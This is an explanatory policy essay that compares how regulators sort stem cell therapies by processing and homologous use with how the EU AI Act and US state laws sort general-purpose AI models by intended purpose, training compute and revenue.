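# What governing stem cell therapies teaches about regulating general-purpose AI models

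## Why compare stem cell therapies with general-purpose AI models?

Stem cells can copy themselves and turn into more specialized cells. Stem cells in an early embryo can become almost any tissue in the body. Those in adult tissues form fewer types of cell. For example, blood stem cells in the bone marrow make blood, and other stem cells renew the skin or the lining of the gut. A stem cell therapy puts living cells that include stem cells, or are described as stem cells, into a patient to repair or replace tissue.

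A general-purpose AI model is software that can perform many different tasks and that other companies can build into many products. Such models have almost nothing physically in common with stem cell therapies, but both are hard to regulate because the laws that apply to them start from a product's intended use, and nobody could list all their uses in advance. Regulators of cell therapies faced this problem first, and there is a record of what they tried.

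### Proven and unproven cell treatments

One stem cell therapy, the blood stem cell transplant, is routine. Doctors usually destroy the patient's own blood-forming cells with chemotherapy or radiation, then infuse healthy blood stem cells, which settle in the marrow and start making blood. These cells come from a donor or from the patient, in which case doctors collect them beforehand. The treatment can cure some leukemias, immune disorders and inherited blood diseases. Doctors had carried out about one million of these transplants worldwide by 2012 and about 1.5 million by 2019, according to *Deciphering the Complexities of Adult Human Steady State and Stress-Induced Hematopoiesis*.

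Few stem cell treatments are proven outside blood and immune disorders. The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), in its *Patient Resources*, calls the range of diseases with proven stem cell treatments "still extremely small". That range grows one disease at a time. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs and biological products before sale, had already licensed Omisirge, a product made from umbilical cord blood, for patients with blood cancers. In late 2025 it approved the same product for severe aplastic anemia, a failure of the bone marrow. The second approval is very narrow. According to AABB's *FDA Approves New Biotherapies for Severe Aplastic Anemia, Marginal Zone Lymphoma* (2025), it covers patients aged six and over who have no compatible donor and who receive a gentler form of the preparatory treatment.

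Unproven stem cell clinics sell cell treatments without the required approval or evidence from controlled trials, and they often offer much the same injection for a long list of conditions. Their products include cord blood, amniotic fluid and cells from the patient's own fat. In *Important Patient and Consumer Information About Regenerative Medicine Therapies* (2021), the FDA warned that it had approved no such product for autism, chronic pain, Parkinson's disease, heart disease or arthritis, among many other conditions. It had received reports of blindness, tumors and infections. It also warned that some sellers cite an entry in the public database of clinical trials as a sign that their product is legal, though an entry doesn't show this. The trade continues, and in August 2026 the agency sent a warning letter over unapproved biological products to R3 Medical Companies, a company in Arizona.

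Biology gives little reason to think that one stem cell injection could treat every condition. *9 Things to Know About Stem Cell Treatments*, from A Closer Look at Stem Cells, explains that stem cells from one tissue do not make the cells of another without careful laboratory work. A patient's own cells are also not automatically safe.

### How one model becomes thousands of products

A developer trains a general-purpose AI model on a very large body of text, images or computer code. Training produces a set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how the model responds to a request. The Ada Lovelace Institute, in *Safe before sale* (2023), calls such systems "foundation models" and gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4, which then powered ChatGPT.

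The model reaches other products by several routes. A company can send requests over the internet to the model on the developer's servers, so a tutoring app and a bank's help desk can run on the same system. A company can also fine-tune the model by training it further on its own specialized data, which makes the company a downstream modifier. If the model is open-weight, meaning the developer has published its weights, anyone can download it, run it on their own machines and alter it. According to 2023 figures from a study that the Ada Lovelace Institute cites, there were "only a few" well-resourced developers, hundreds of millions of users and potentially thousands of applications, in fields from education to finance.

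Premarket approval is the usual way to keep dangerous medical products off the market. The maker may not sell a product until a regulator has accepted evidence that it is safe and effective. For drugs, the Ada Lovelace Institute describes three rounds of human trials. The first looks for a safe dose in fewer than 100 participants over several months. The second takes up to several hundred patients and up to two years, and the third can involve 3,000 people and run for one to four years. The regulator and the maker agree beforehand on the endpoints, meaning the outcomes that will count as success.

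Every step of this process depends on the product's intended purpose, which is the use its maker states for it. That purpose determines which patients to enroll, what to measure, and how much risk the benefit could justify. A clinic offering unproven therapies might list thirty purposes without testing for any of them. The developer of a general-purpose model can truthfully say that it has many purposes, most of which customers have not thought of yet.

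Generality is also where the comparison starts to weaken. Clinics mostly just claim that their injections treat many conditions, whereas AI models really do have many uses, which is why people buy them. A regulator can tell a cell company to pick one disease and prove its case, as the maker of Omisirge did twice, but an AI developer told to pick one use would no longer have a general-purpose product.

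Published work has compared AI with drugs and medical devices, but none seems to compare it directly with stem cell therapies. The entries below are therefore mostly inferences from how the two industries operate.

| | Stem cell therapies | General-purpose AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the product | Drug companies, hospitals, and clinics that process cells on site | Large AI developers, plus downstream modifiers who alter their models |
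| How many makers | Few licensed manufacturers, many clinics | Few developers of the most capable models, many modifiers |
| Can others copy it? | Others can copy the method, but each batch needs human tissue, equipment and staff | Anyone who holds the weights can copy them exactly, at almost no cost |
| Who bears the harm | Mostly the patient, who agreed to the treatment | Users, and also people who never touched the model, such as the target of a fraud |
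| Is the harm visible? | Blindness or infection is plain to see; a treatment that merely does nothing is hard to spot without a controlled trial | Often scattered over many people and hard to trace to one model |
| How fast the product changes | Approved products change slowly; a clinic can change its recipe at will | New models appear within months, and further training can alter an old one at any time |

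### Carpenter's four points of weak fit

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA's drug regulation, has examined most closely whether FDA-style rules could work for AI. In *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Carpenter (2024) defines approval regulation as a system in which the regulator requires a firm to experiment on its product, sees the results, and uses them to decide whether the firm may sell it. Both the experiments and the veto are necessary, so the fees and forms that many governments require before a business may sell something don't qualify.

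He argues that such a system assumes there is an identifiable product with an identifiable firm behind it. It also assumes that officials can see that development and testing are happening, and that they can name and count the possible harms. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, fits these assumptions badly in four ways.

The most basic problem is defining the product. If a regulator counts every fine-tuned variant as a new product, inspectors will have too many to review carefully and will miss dangerous ones. If it counts only the big original models, dangerous variants will go unreviewed. Variants also make it harder to pool data. A drug trial can combine results from thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule, but a changing family of models has no such uniform unit. Carpenter considers the reply that AI developers test models by attacking them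 to find weaknesses, which resembles bank stress tests and needs no large uniform sample. He agrees that this helps, but he knows of no financial regulator that requires a stress test before a product can be released.

Deep uncertainty about harm is, in his view, perhaps the most important obstacle. Insurers often describe the total harm up to time *t* with a simple model:

$$X(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Y_i$$

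Here *N(t)* is the number of accidents so far and *Y<sub>i</sub>* is the harm from the *i*-th accident. Pharmacologists can estimate both for liver damage from a drug, because they can count the cases and have decades of records on what a case tends to lead to. Nobody has the distribution of *Y* for a catastrophe that an AI system causes, because estimating it requires a list of what can go wrong. Carpenter suggests that experts write out possible scenarios in advance, much as military planners run war games, so that regulators don't assume the worst event on record is the worst one possible. He adds that a horrifying scenario should not by itself trigger the strictest rule.

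A bad drug injures the people who take it, but harm from an AI model may also spread across borders. Developers may also move to wherever testing is cheapest. Common international rules would then matter far more for AI than for medicine.

Finally, if production is dispersed and many small groups can build or alter capable models out of sight, a regulator can't require tests of models it doesn't know exist. Drug regulators have help with this problem, since insurers refuse to pay for unlicensed treatment and other agencies police illegal drugs. Even so, required studies can go unfinished. Five years after the FDA's 2008 drug approvals, the makers had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies, according to a count Carpenter cites.

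He leaves open the possibility that approval regulation could work for AI. If training frontier models stays so expensive that only a few firms can do it, officials could monitor those firms. A government could also start by requiring developers to register models, learn from the registrations, and tighten or drop the rules later.

Stem cell therapies are a more useful precedent than pills because they break some of Carpenter's assumptions while still being medicine. The product is hard to define when each patient's own tissue is the raw material, so US rules depend on how heavily a clinic processes the cells and whether they do the same job in the patient as before. Production is dispersed among clinics. Patients usually pay those clinics themselves, so there is no insurer that could refuse to cover the treatment. On the other two points, cell therapy resembles the rest of medicine, since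 doctors can identify and count most of the injuries, and the injuries are mostly confined to the patient. The record of cell regulation can therefore offer some guidance on hard-to-define products and dispersed sellers, but very little on unprecedented catastrophes.

### The case for an approval gate

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, was more firmly in favor. Its staff reviewed the literature, interviewed 20 experts, and concluded that general-purpose models are at least as complex as the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices, more novel, and possibly just as dangerous. They recommended that developers notify regulators before large training runs, undergo outside audits, and obtain approval before release. The review for that approval would cover risks that appear in every use of a model. In high-risk fields such as medicine, the finished application would also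 need approval.

A product's potential to do grave harm is a reason to want some control over it, but does not show that this particular control would work. The main difficulty, which the institute itself raises, is that a good gate stands at the point where a risk has become identifiable but has not yet spread, and experts do not agree where that point is for general-purpose models. The institute gives the example of a criminal who uses GPT-4 to write code for stealing personal information. The risk may have arisen in training, when the model learned to program, or only after release, when it complied with the request. It may have spread through the public chatbot, other companies' applications or a leak of the weights.

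For this reason the institute would start with light approval requirements and strong disclosure duties, then set firm thresholds once regulators know what to test for. In practice, this is close to Carpenter's registration scheme. The disagreement is mainly about who carries the burden in the meantime, which the institute would place on developers from the start.

### What an analogy can show

In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report from the American research organization RAND, Vermeer (2024) used the historical method to compare AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He asked whether each technology posed security or safety risks, whether it had both military and civilian uses, how hard it was for newcomers to enter the field, and whether it involved physical things that a government could control.

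The last of these mattered a great deal. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have concentrated on fissile material, test explosions and missiles, all of which inspectors can look for. Encryption, by contrast, is mathematics and software. The US government treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export for about two decades, but the people the government most wanted to keep from getting it got it anyway. Meanwhile, American software firms lost sales, and the weakened versions built for export left security holes that engineers were still finding in 2023.

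By this test, a stem cell therapy is more like nuclear technology, because it involves a clinic at a fixed address, a machine that processes the tissue, and a patient who is physically present. A model's weights are more like encryption, although the specialized chips that developers use for training are physical. Rules that depend on inspecting or seizing something will therefore probably carry over badly to open-weight models, and better to large training runs. Vermeer is cautious about how far such reasoning applies, and quotes the legal scholar Matthijs Maas: "half the lessons from history are wrong, but we don't know which half".

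For any mechanism that regulators tried on cell therapies, it helps to know what it was meant to do, what it did, and which conditions the result depended on. We can't judge whether the result would recur elsewhere without knowing those conditions. Mandatory trials are an example. Carpenter points out that drug companies have a strong reason to behave well before the FDA because their profits depend on future approvals. A clinic that sells a single injection has no future approvals to protect. A large AI developer that releases several models a year would be in the drug companies' position, while someone fine-tuning a downloaded model at home would be in the clinic's.

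## How did regulators sort cell therapies whose uses they could not list?

The FDA's early rules for human tissue addressed infection. A surgeon who grafted bone from a dead donor needed to know that the donor had not carried HIV or hepatitis, but could assume that the graft would function as bone. By the 1990s laboratories had learned to extract cells from tissue, change them and grow them in large numbers, and the effects of these cells in a patient were much harder to predict. The FDA proposed a new scheme in 1997 and finalized it in 2001, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Ninth Circuit Rules on FDA Regulation of HCT/Ps* (2025), a briefing for the US Congress.

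Congress had passed no law on these products, and the main drug statute still does not mention them, so the FDA built the scheme from two powers it already had. It could act to prevent the spread of communicable disease, and it could regulate drugs, which the statute defines as anything intended to treat a disease or to affect the structure or function of the body. Almost any cell treatment fits that definition, so the FDA could have required drug approval for every skin graft. Instead, it set out the conditions under which a product would not need approval and left all other products subject to the drug law.

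### The default and the ways out of it

The current text, Part 1271 of the federal food and drug regulations, is in the eCFR's *Human Cells, Tissues, and Cellular and Tissue-Based Products*, from the government's online code. It covers products that contain human cells or tissue and are meant to go into a patient, from corneas and heart valves to blood stem cells. By default, such a product is a drug, a biological product or a medical device. For a cell therapy this normally means premarket approval. The product drops to a lighter tier only if it meets all four of these criteria:

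1. Its maker has only minimally manipulated it, meaning that the processing left the relevant original characteristics of the cells or tissue unchanged.
2. Its maker intends it only for homologous use, meaning that it will do the same basic job in the recipient as it did in the donor.
3. Its maker has not combined it with anything except water, simple salt or sugar solutions, or an agent that sterilizes, preserves or stores it. Even these must not raise new safety concerns.
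4. It has no effect on the whole body and does not depend on the metabolism of living cells for its main function. A product that fails this test can still qualify if the cells come from the patient or a close blood relative, or if they are for reproduction.

The limit on living cells is broad. Without the exception for reproduction, a fertility clinic would need drug approval to use a stranger's donated egg, because an egg is useless unless it is alive.

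A company in the lighter tier must register with the FDA within five days of starting operations, list its products, screen donors for infections, and follow rules on its premises, equipment and storage. It doesn't have to wait for permission or show that its product works. Companies in the strict tier must meet the infection rules as well as everything the drug law requires.

Clinics can also avoid both tiers through the same-surgical-procedure exception. None of these rules apply to a clinic that removes tissue from a patient and implants "such" tissue in the same patient during the same operation. The FDA reasoned that the risks would generally be no different from those of the surgery itself. But the word "such" means that the clinic must put back the same tissue it removed. Clinics selling stromal vascular fraction (SVF), the cell mixture extracted from a patient's fat, said they met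 this requirement because the stem cells were inside the fat when the surgeon removed it. The FDA said the tissue removed was the fat, so SVF did not qualify. Federal appeals courts sided with the FDA, and in October 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the clinics' appeal, as AABB reported.

### Four products

The FDA's guidance *Regulatory Considerations for Human Cells, Tissues, and Cellular and Tissue-Based Products* (2020) applies the first two criteria to dozens of examples. The FDA classifies four common kinds of treatment as follows.

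| Product | Has processing changed it? | Does it do its old job? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone marrow transplant | Very little | Yes, it makes blood | Outside the rules |
| Patient's own fat, rinsed and moved to the breast | Very little | Yes, it cushions and supports | Exempt if moved in one operation, otherwise the lighter tier |
| SVF injected into an arthritic knee | Yes, the fat's structure is gone | No, fat does not regrow cartilage | Premarket approval |
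| Blood stem cells multiplied in culture | Yes, culture alters the cells | Yes, they rebuild the marrow | Premarket approval |

The definition of a regulated product excludes bone marrow only if doctors process it minimally, add nothing significant to it, and use it for its normal purpose. If a doctor infuses marrow cells into an artery after a heart attack to limit damage to the heart muscle, the treatment needs approval, because marrow does not normally protect heart muscle.

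Doctors can also collect blood stem cells from a donor's bloodstream, after giving the donor a drug that drives the cells out of the marrow. These cells do the same job as a marrow transplant but are regulated differently. Cells from the patient's own blood or a sister's can meet all four criteria. Cells from a stranger's blood do not, on the wording of the rule, because their effect depends on the metabolism of living cells and the donor is not a relative. Cells of the same kind, given for the same purpose, can therefore fall under the lighter tier, the strict tier or neither, depending on where they came from.

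Fat moved to the breast is a simpler case. The FDA classes fat as a structural tissue because its main function is to cushion and support. It does the same in the breast as it did in the abdomen, so the change of place doesn't matter. The agency applies the same reasoning to pancreatic islets, the clusters of cells that regulate blood sugar. When surgeons transplant them into the liver, the use is still homologous because the islets regulate blood sugar there too.

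To make SVF, a clinic removes fat by liposuction and breaks it down with enzymes or mechanical force to extract the cells inside. This destroys the fat cells and connective tissue that made the fat a cushion, so the FDA counts it as more than minimal manipulation. Injecting SVF into the knee to regrow cartilage is also not homologous use, so the treatment fails two criteria.

Cells grown in culture can fall into the strict tier even when their use is homologous. In one of the FDA's examples, a company grows stem cells from umbilical cord blood with nutrients and growth factors to produce enough to rebuild a patient's bone marrow. That use is homologous, but culture changes the proteins the cells make and can alter their ability to renew themselves and form other cells, which is enough to put the product in the strict tier. Omisirge contains cells grown in this way.

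### Why the tests need no list of uses

The minimal manipulation and homologous use tests both compare a product with the tissue it came from. A donated heart valve has already kept blood flowing in one direction for decades, which is fairly good evidence of what it will do in somebody else. The more a company changes the tissue, or the more its new use differs from its original function, the less this evidence helps predict how the product will behave. The FDA gives this reason for both tests.

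The FDA can classify a clinic's new use for fat cells without having listed it in advance. Officials need to know what fat does in the body and whether the clinic is using it for that. If it isn't, the existing rules already put the product in the strict tier. Gaps in the evidence also count against the company, because the FDA treats a process as more than minimal manipulation if there is no information showing that it is minimal.

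Selling one product for many conditions makes it harder to qualify for the lighter tier. The FDA warns in its guidance that a product offered as an unproven treatment for "a myriad of diseases or conditions" is probably not intended for homologous use only. A tissue has only a few basic functions, so a clinic that advertises one for thirty conditions is almost certainly claiming that it does something it doesn't normally do in the body.

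A company also can't qualify for the lighter tier by discovering a new function. The FDA interprets basic functions as those that people commonly attribute to a tissue, which shouldn't take a laboratory study to establish. The amniotic membrane, which surrounds a fetus in the womb, is a barrier and a covering. Laying it over a damaged eye for protection is therefore a homologous use, but selling it to reduce scarring and inflammation isn't, although the FDA accepts that it might have those effects. The strict tier therefore contains products that may well work. Their makers have to prove that they do, whereas the maker of a corneal graft can rely on common knowledge about corneas.

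The two comparisons leave out some things that matter to a patient, most obviously where the cells are injected. The FDA regards injections into the bloodstream, the eye or the central nervous system as more dangerous than injections into the skin or a joint. It uses that difference to decide which violations to pursue first, but the criteria don't include it, so SVF for an eye disease and SVF for a sore knee are in the same tier.

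### The European version

The European Union uses nearly the same two tests, but to define which treatments enter the strict tier rather than which leave it, as the American rules do. Under Regulation 1394/2007 on advanced therapy medicines, a treatment made from cells or tissue needs EU-wide approval if either its maker has subjected the material to "substantial manipulation" or it will serve a different essential function in the recipient. Other cells and tissues come under separate EU rules on donation, testing and storage. Much like the US rules, these exempt a patient's own tissue when it is removed and grafted back in a single operation. A new regulation will replace these separate rules in August 2027 and require makers to follow up patients in proportion to the risk.

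Japan took a less similar route, sorting treatments into three risk classes with committees to review them.

The EU regulation also has a list, but it covers processes rather than uses, naming techniques that do not count as substantial manipulation, such as cutting, grinding, shaping, freezing and separating cells. This gives companies more certainty than the American test, under which the same technique can count as minimal manipulation for one tissue but not for another. According to the FDA, grinding bone into chips is normally minimal manipulation because the chips can still support other bone, while grinding amniotic membrane into particles is not, because the particles no longer form a barrier. In Europe, grinding alone would not put either product in the strict tier.

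But any list of techniques needs interpreting. "Separating cells" could easily describe what a clinic does when it makes SVF. The expert committee on advanced therapies at the European Medicines Agency, which evaluates medicines for the EU, has resolved most of this ambiguity. It treats using enzymes to break the connections between cells as substantial manipulation. Companies can ask the committee how it would classify a product and get a recommendation within 60 days.

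The largest difference is the hospital exemption, which has no real American counterpart. A hospital can treat a patient with an advanced therapy that has no EU-wide approval, provided that:

- someone prepares it on a non-routine basis, to set quality standards
- the hospital is in the same member state as the place of preparation
- a doctor takes exclusive professional responsibility for its use
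- the product is custom-made for one patient on an individual prescription.

The national regulator must authorize the manufacturing, so this is still some way from the American surgical exception, under which a clinic asks nobody.

The exemption suits treatments for which no company would pay for a trial, such as a graft for a very rare injury. Its weakness is that it covers only "non-routine" preparation but sets no number of patients at which preparation becomes routine, and member states have drawn the line in different places. A hospital could also treat patients for years without producing evidence that anyone else could use. In 2023 the European Commission proposed keeping the exemption but requiring hospitals to report data on use, safety and effectiveness to the national regulator at least once a year.

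### Fights at the boundary

In the less strict American tier, a company registers and starts selling, while in the strict tier it may need years of trials, which could lead a small tissue bank to drop the product. Companies therefore have reason to pay lawyers to argue about details such as how an umbilical cord is sliced, if those details decide the tier. At an FDA workshop in February 2025, one industry proposal was to add low-risk and medium-risk categories within the strict tier, with different evidence requirements for each. That would narrow the gap in requirements but create more boundaries to argue about.

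Much of the dispute is over minimal manipulation, which has two definitions. For structural tissue such as bone, skin or fat, the maker must not alter the original characteristics that make the tissue useful for reconstruction, repair or replacement. For cells and nonstructural tissue, such as blood stem cells, the maker must not alter the relevant biological characteristics. A company that concentrates stem cells from donated blood meets the test because the cells can still rebuild bone marrow. A clinic that isolates cells from fat fails it because the FDA considers whether the fat can still cushion the body, even though the cells themselves might be no more altered than those from blood. The appeals court that ruled on cells isolated from fat in 2024 reasoned that if the cells were the right thing to compare, the clinics' procedure would not involve more than minimal manipulation.

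Besides providing structure, fat stores energy and contains many kinds of cell. The FDA acknowledges that some tissues have both structural and other functions, but it requires each product to be classified as either structural or nonstructural, based on what the tissue was like in the donor before processing. This stops a company from choosing whichever definition its process satisfies. It also means that a single decision about how to classify fat determined how a whole industry's product was regulated.

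In March 2026 a federal judge rejected part of this approach. Vitti Labs, a tissue bank, had developed CORDGRAFT, small sheets of umbilical cord that surgeons would use to cover and protect nerves and tendons. The company makes the sheets by slicing the cord lengthwise. The FDA reasoned that the cord's only relevant characteristic was to carry blood between mother and fetus, which it can't do once slit open. The agency therefore classed CORDGRAFT as a biological product without going on to the other three criteria.

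In *Vitti Labs, LLC v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri reversed that decision. Benesch's *Federal Court Hands Major Win to Tissue Product Manufacturers* (2026), a law firm's note to clients in the industry, explains the court's reasoning. The definition refers to a tissue's usefulness for repair, and the recipient is the one who needs repair, so the FDA could not consider only what the cord did for the donor. A cord also cushions and resists compression, which could help a recipient. The judge gave no special weight to the FDA's reading of its own rule.

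The ruling is narrower than the industry's celebration suggests. It is one district court's decision, and Vitti's own lawyers at Keller and Heckman note that it can be appealed. The court also sent the product back to the FDA without putting it in the lighter tier, so the agency still has to decide what follows when slicing leaves the cushioning intact but ends the cord's use as a tube. The donor-only reading still had a practical advantage, because a tissue's function in a healthy body is fairly settled, while the list of ways it might help a recipient can grow with every new product. If other courts follow this one, the FDA will have to argue about usefulness at a stage where it had tried to avoid the subject.

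MiMedx, which sells a wound dressing made of particles of human tissue, won a lawsuit against the FDA because the agency had classified similar products inconsistently. In March 2024 the FDA confirmed that the dressing, Axiofill, did not qualify for the lighter tier, MiMedx (2024) announced. The company sued. By its account, the FDA treated at least three nearly identical products on the market differently. The agency had placed the first of them in the lighter tier, and MiMedx had relied on that precedent when it launched Axiofill in September 2022. In 2026 a federal judge vacated the FDA's classification of Axiofill as a biological product. The classification was arbitrary, according to Law360's *FDA Must Revisit MiMedx Wound Care Powder Classification*, because the FDA had classed similar products as medical devices.

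This is a predictable drawback of general tests. A list of approved products would not have covered new ones, but two officials reading it would get the same answer. Words such as "relevant" and "basic" require officials to judge each product separately, and their judgments can become inconsistent. The case also shows that companies first classify their products themselves. Axiofill had been on sale for about eighteen months when the FDA issued its formal decision, and it stayed on sale during the lawsuit. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that the company's chief executive told investors the agency had never asked for its withdrawal.

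Homologous use has a different weakness, because it depends on what the seller intends. The FDA infers intent from labels, advertising, websites and what the company's representatives say. It can also consider the circumstances of a sale, so keeping quiet about a purpose does not automatically protect a seller. But claims are much easier to change than a manufacturing process. A clinic can delete "arthritis" from its website and go on giving the same injection to the same patients. An inspector who finds enzymes and a centrifuge has firmer evidence. SVF also fails the processing test, so the FDA does not have to rely on the clinic's claims to regulate it.

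A product can also pass the tests easily and still worry people. AlloClae is an injectable fat from dead donors. Cosmetic surgeons use it to fill out breasts without an operation to harvest the patient's own fat. CBS News' *Nonsurgical breast enhancement using cadaver fat sparks fight over human tissue regulation* describes a fight, centered on AlloClae, over who regulates human tissue in New York. Sky News Arabia reported in 2026 that, according to court documents, the state's health authorities are investigating the product.

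The surgical exception can't apply to AlloClae, since the fat comes from somebody else, but the lighter tier might. Filling out a breast is homologous use for fat, and cushioning doesn't depend on the cells' metabolism, so the result would depend mainly on whether the processing preserved the fat's bulk and softness. If it did, federal rules would require the company to screen the donor for infections, but not to run a trial that followed the injected fat for five years. The FDA designed the lighter tier for tissue whose behavior surgeons already understood, but fat from a dead donor may meet every criterion before anyone has enough experience to know how it behaves in a healthy breast.

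## Can general-purpose AI models be sorted the same way?

The FDA can sort a new cell product because its cells come from a tissue that doctors already understand. A general-purpose AI model has no comparable source, may be only a few months old, and has no basic function that anyone can name. Legislators in Europe and the United States have therefore sorted AI by the finished product's purpose and by how much computation was used to train the model inside it.

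### Tiers by purpose

The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed attempt so far. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the law had no chapter on general-purpose models, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. The proposal sorted AI systems, meaning finished products, by the risk of their use. The final law kept this approach. It bans a few uses, sets demanding requirements for high-risk ones, requires some disclosure from other systems, such as chatbots, and leaves the rest unregulated.

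This default is the opposite of the American one for cells. A cell product normally needs premarket approval unless it meets all four criteria for the lighter tier, whereas an AI system avoids the strict "high-risk" tier unless its purpose is on a list. The list includes uses in employment, education, law enforcement and border management. Some AI systems used as safety components in other regulated products are also high-risk. In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products, partly because the technical standards were late.

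The intended purpose is the use that the provider, the company responsible for the system, describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The Commission published draft guidelines on this in May 2026, and *EU AI Act News* (2026), an update from the law firm Mayer Brown, gives some of their recruitment examples. A tool that looks for discriminatory wording in a job advertisement is not high-risk, but one that ranks candidates is high-risk if the employer relies mainly on its scores. A tool that writes job descriptions could be exempt if a human has already chosen the required qualifications, but it is high-risk if it chooses them itself. The same language model could power all three tools, much as the same kind of blood stem cell can fall into different tiers.

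A general assistant that will attempt any of these tasks is harder to place. Under the draft guidelines, if a provider presents its system as broadly applicable and does not exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses, which makes it high-risk. This rule is the Act's closest equivalent to the FDA's strict default, and it resembles the FDA's suspicion of cell products sold for a long list of diseases. However, a provider may be able to leave the strict tier just by excluding high-risk uses in its documents.

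### Tiers by training compute

OpenAI released ChatGPT while EU legislators were still negotiating the Act. The legislators responded by adding a parallel set of rules for models, according to *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE. These rules depend on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

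The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use training compute as a criterion because the Commission considered it infeasible to list the capabilities and tasks that make a model general-purpose, and wanted something companies could check easily. The threshold is 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. A model above this threshold normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The rules for general-purpose models don't apply, for example, to a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP only to transcribe speech, because it performs a single task.

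Developers of general-purpose models must document them for regulators and for the companies that build on them. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

The Act presumes that a model above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP has capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which puts it in a stricter tier for models with "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text with the 2026 amendments, still has this figure. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) collected estimates that put OpenAI's GPT-4 over the threshold, at 2.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and Meta's Llama-3-70B under it, at 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>.

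Developers in the stricter tier must evaluate their models, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the tier's threshold, which can be before training begins. But even this tier is much weaker than premarket approval, because developers don't need the Commission's permission to release a model.

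A developer can argue that its model does not belong in the tier, but it bears the burden of proof. In this respect the tier does resemble the FDA's approach, in which missing evidence counts against the company. The developer's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The developer can't rely on its safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses risks that someone must manage.

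The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The criteria include the number of parameters and the quality or size of the training data, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*. Starting six months after the designation, the developer can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

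Developers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare the documentation for regulators or for companies that build on their models, and developers outside the EU don't need a representative there. All of them still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and let anyone use, change and redistribute the model for free. A license that limits use to research or requires large users to pay does not qualify.

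These exemptions end once a model is in the systemic-risk tier. The FDA justified the surgical exception for cells by its low added risk. The EU instead justifies its exemptions by arguing that open models help research and are already transparent, which does not show that they are safer.

A fixed number also becomes outdated. Which models count as "the most advanced models" changes over time, so if training runs keep growing, more and more models far behind them will cross 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary. In February 2026, a review of it was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which cites an internal note. The tests for cells don't need this kind of updating, because a heart valve does the same job today as it did in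 2001.

### Compute and revenue in American state laws

California's law, SB 53, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A company that trains, or starts to train, a model above that threshold is a "frontier developer". One with more than $500 million in annual revenue is a "large frontier developer" and has additional obligations, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. A state agency must advise the legislature every year on whether to update these definitions.

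New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same two numbers. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the original version defined large developers by compute, but an amendment replaced that definition with the revenue test to match California's. The law does not cover companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

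A company's revenue shows very little about whether its model is dangerous, since a startup could train a powerful model with investors' money before it had many customers. Revenue does show whether the company can afford lawyers and a testing team. The FDA's tiers for cells ignore the size of the clinic, which is harsher on small businesses but means that a patient's protection doesn't depend on the seller's revenue.

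None of these laws has a strict default like the FDA's.

### When does a changed model become a new one?

The FDA's minimal manipulation test has a rough counterpart in the EU's rules on downstream modifiers. If a company further trains someone else's general-purpose model, the Commission has to decide whether that company is now responsible for a new model. In principle it looks for a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, but in practice its guidelines use a simpler indicator, which is whether the modifier used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

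Suppose a developer trained a model with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a little more than the estimate for GPT-4. A third of that is 10<sup>25</sup>. Another company then trains the model further with 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP:

$$\frac{10^{22}}{3 \times 10^{25}} \approx 0.00033 = 0.033\%$$

The company would have to do a thousand times as much training to reach the threshold. But 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP is still a lot of training. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for every token (a word or part of a word). So 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP is enough to train a model with 100 billion parameters on about 17 billion tokens, or the text of more than 100,000 books. With that much material, a company could teach a model a great deal about chemistry or hacking and still not count as the provider of a new model.

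Under the guidelines, modifiers who don't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. This produces some odd results. The table shows what would happen to two modifiers, one using 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and the other 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>.

| Original model | Does the modifier know its compute? | Line for the modifier | 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
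|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, systemic risk | Yes | 10<sup>25</sup> | Under | Under |
| 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, systemic risk | No | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Under | Over |
| 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, no systemic risk | Yes | 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Under | Over |
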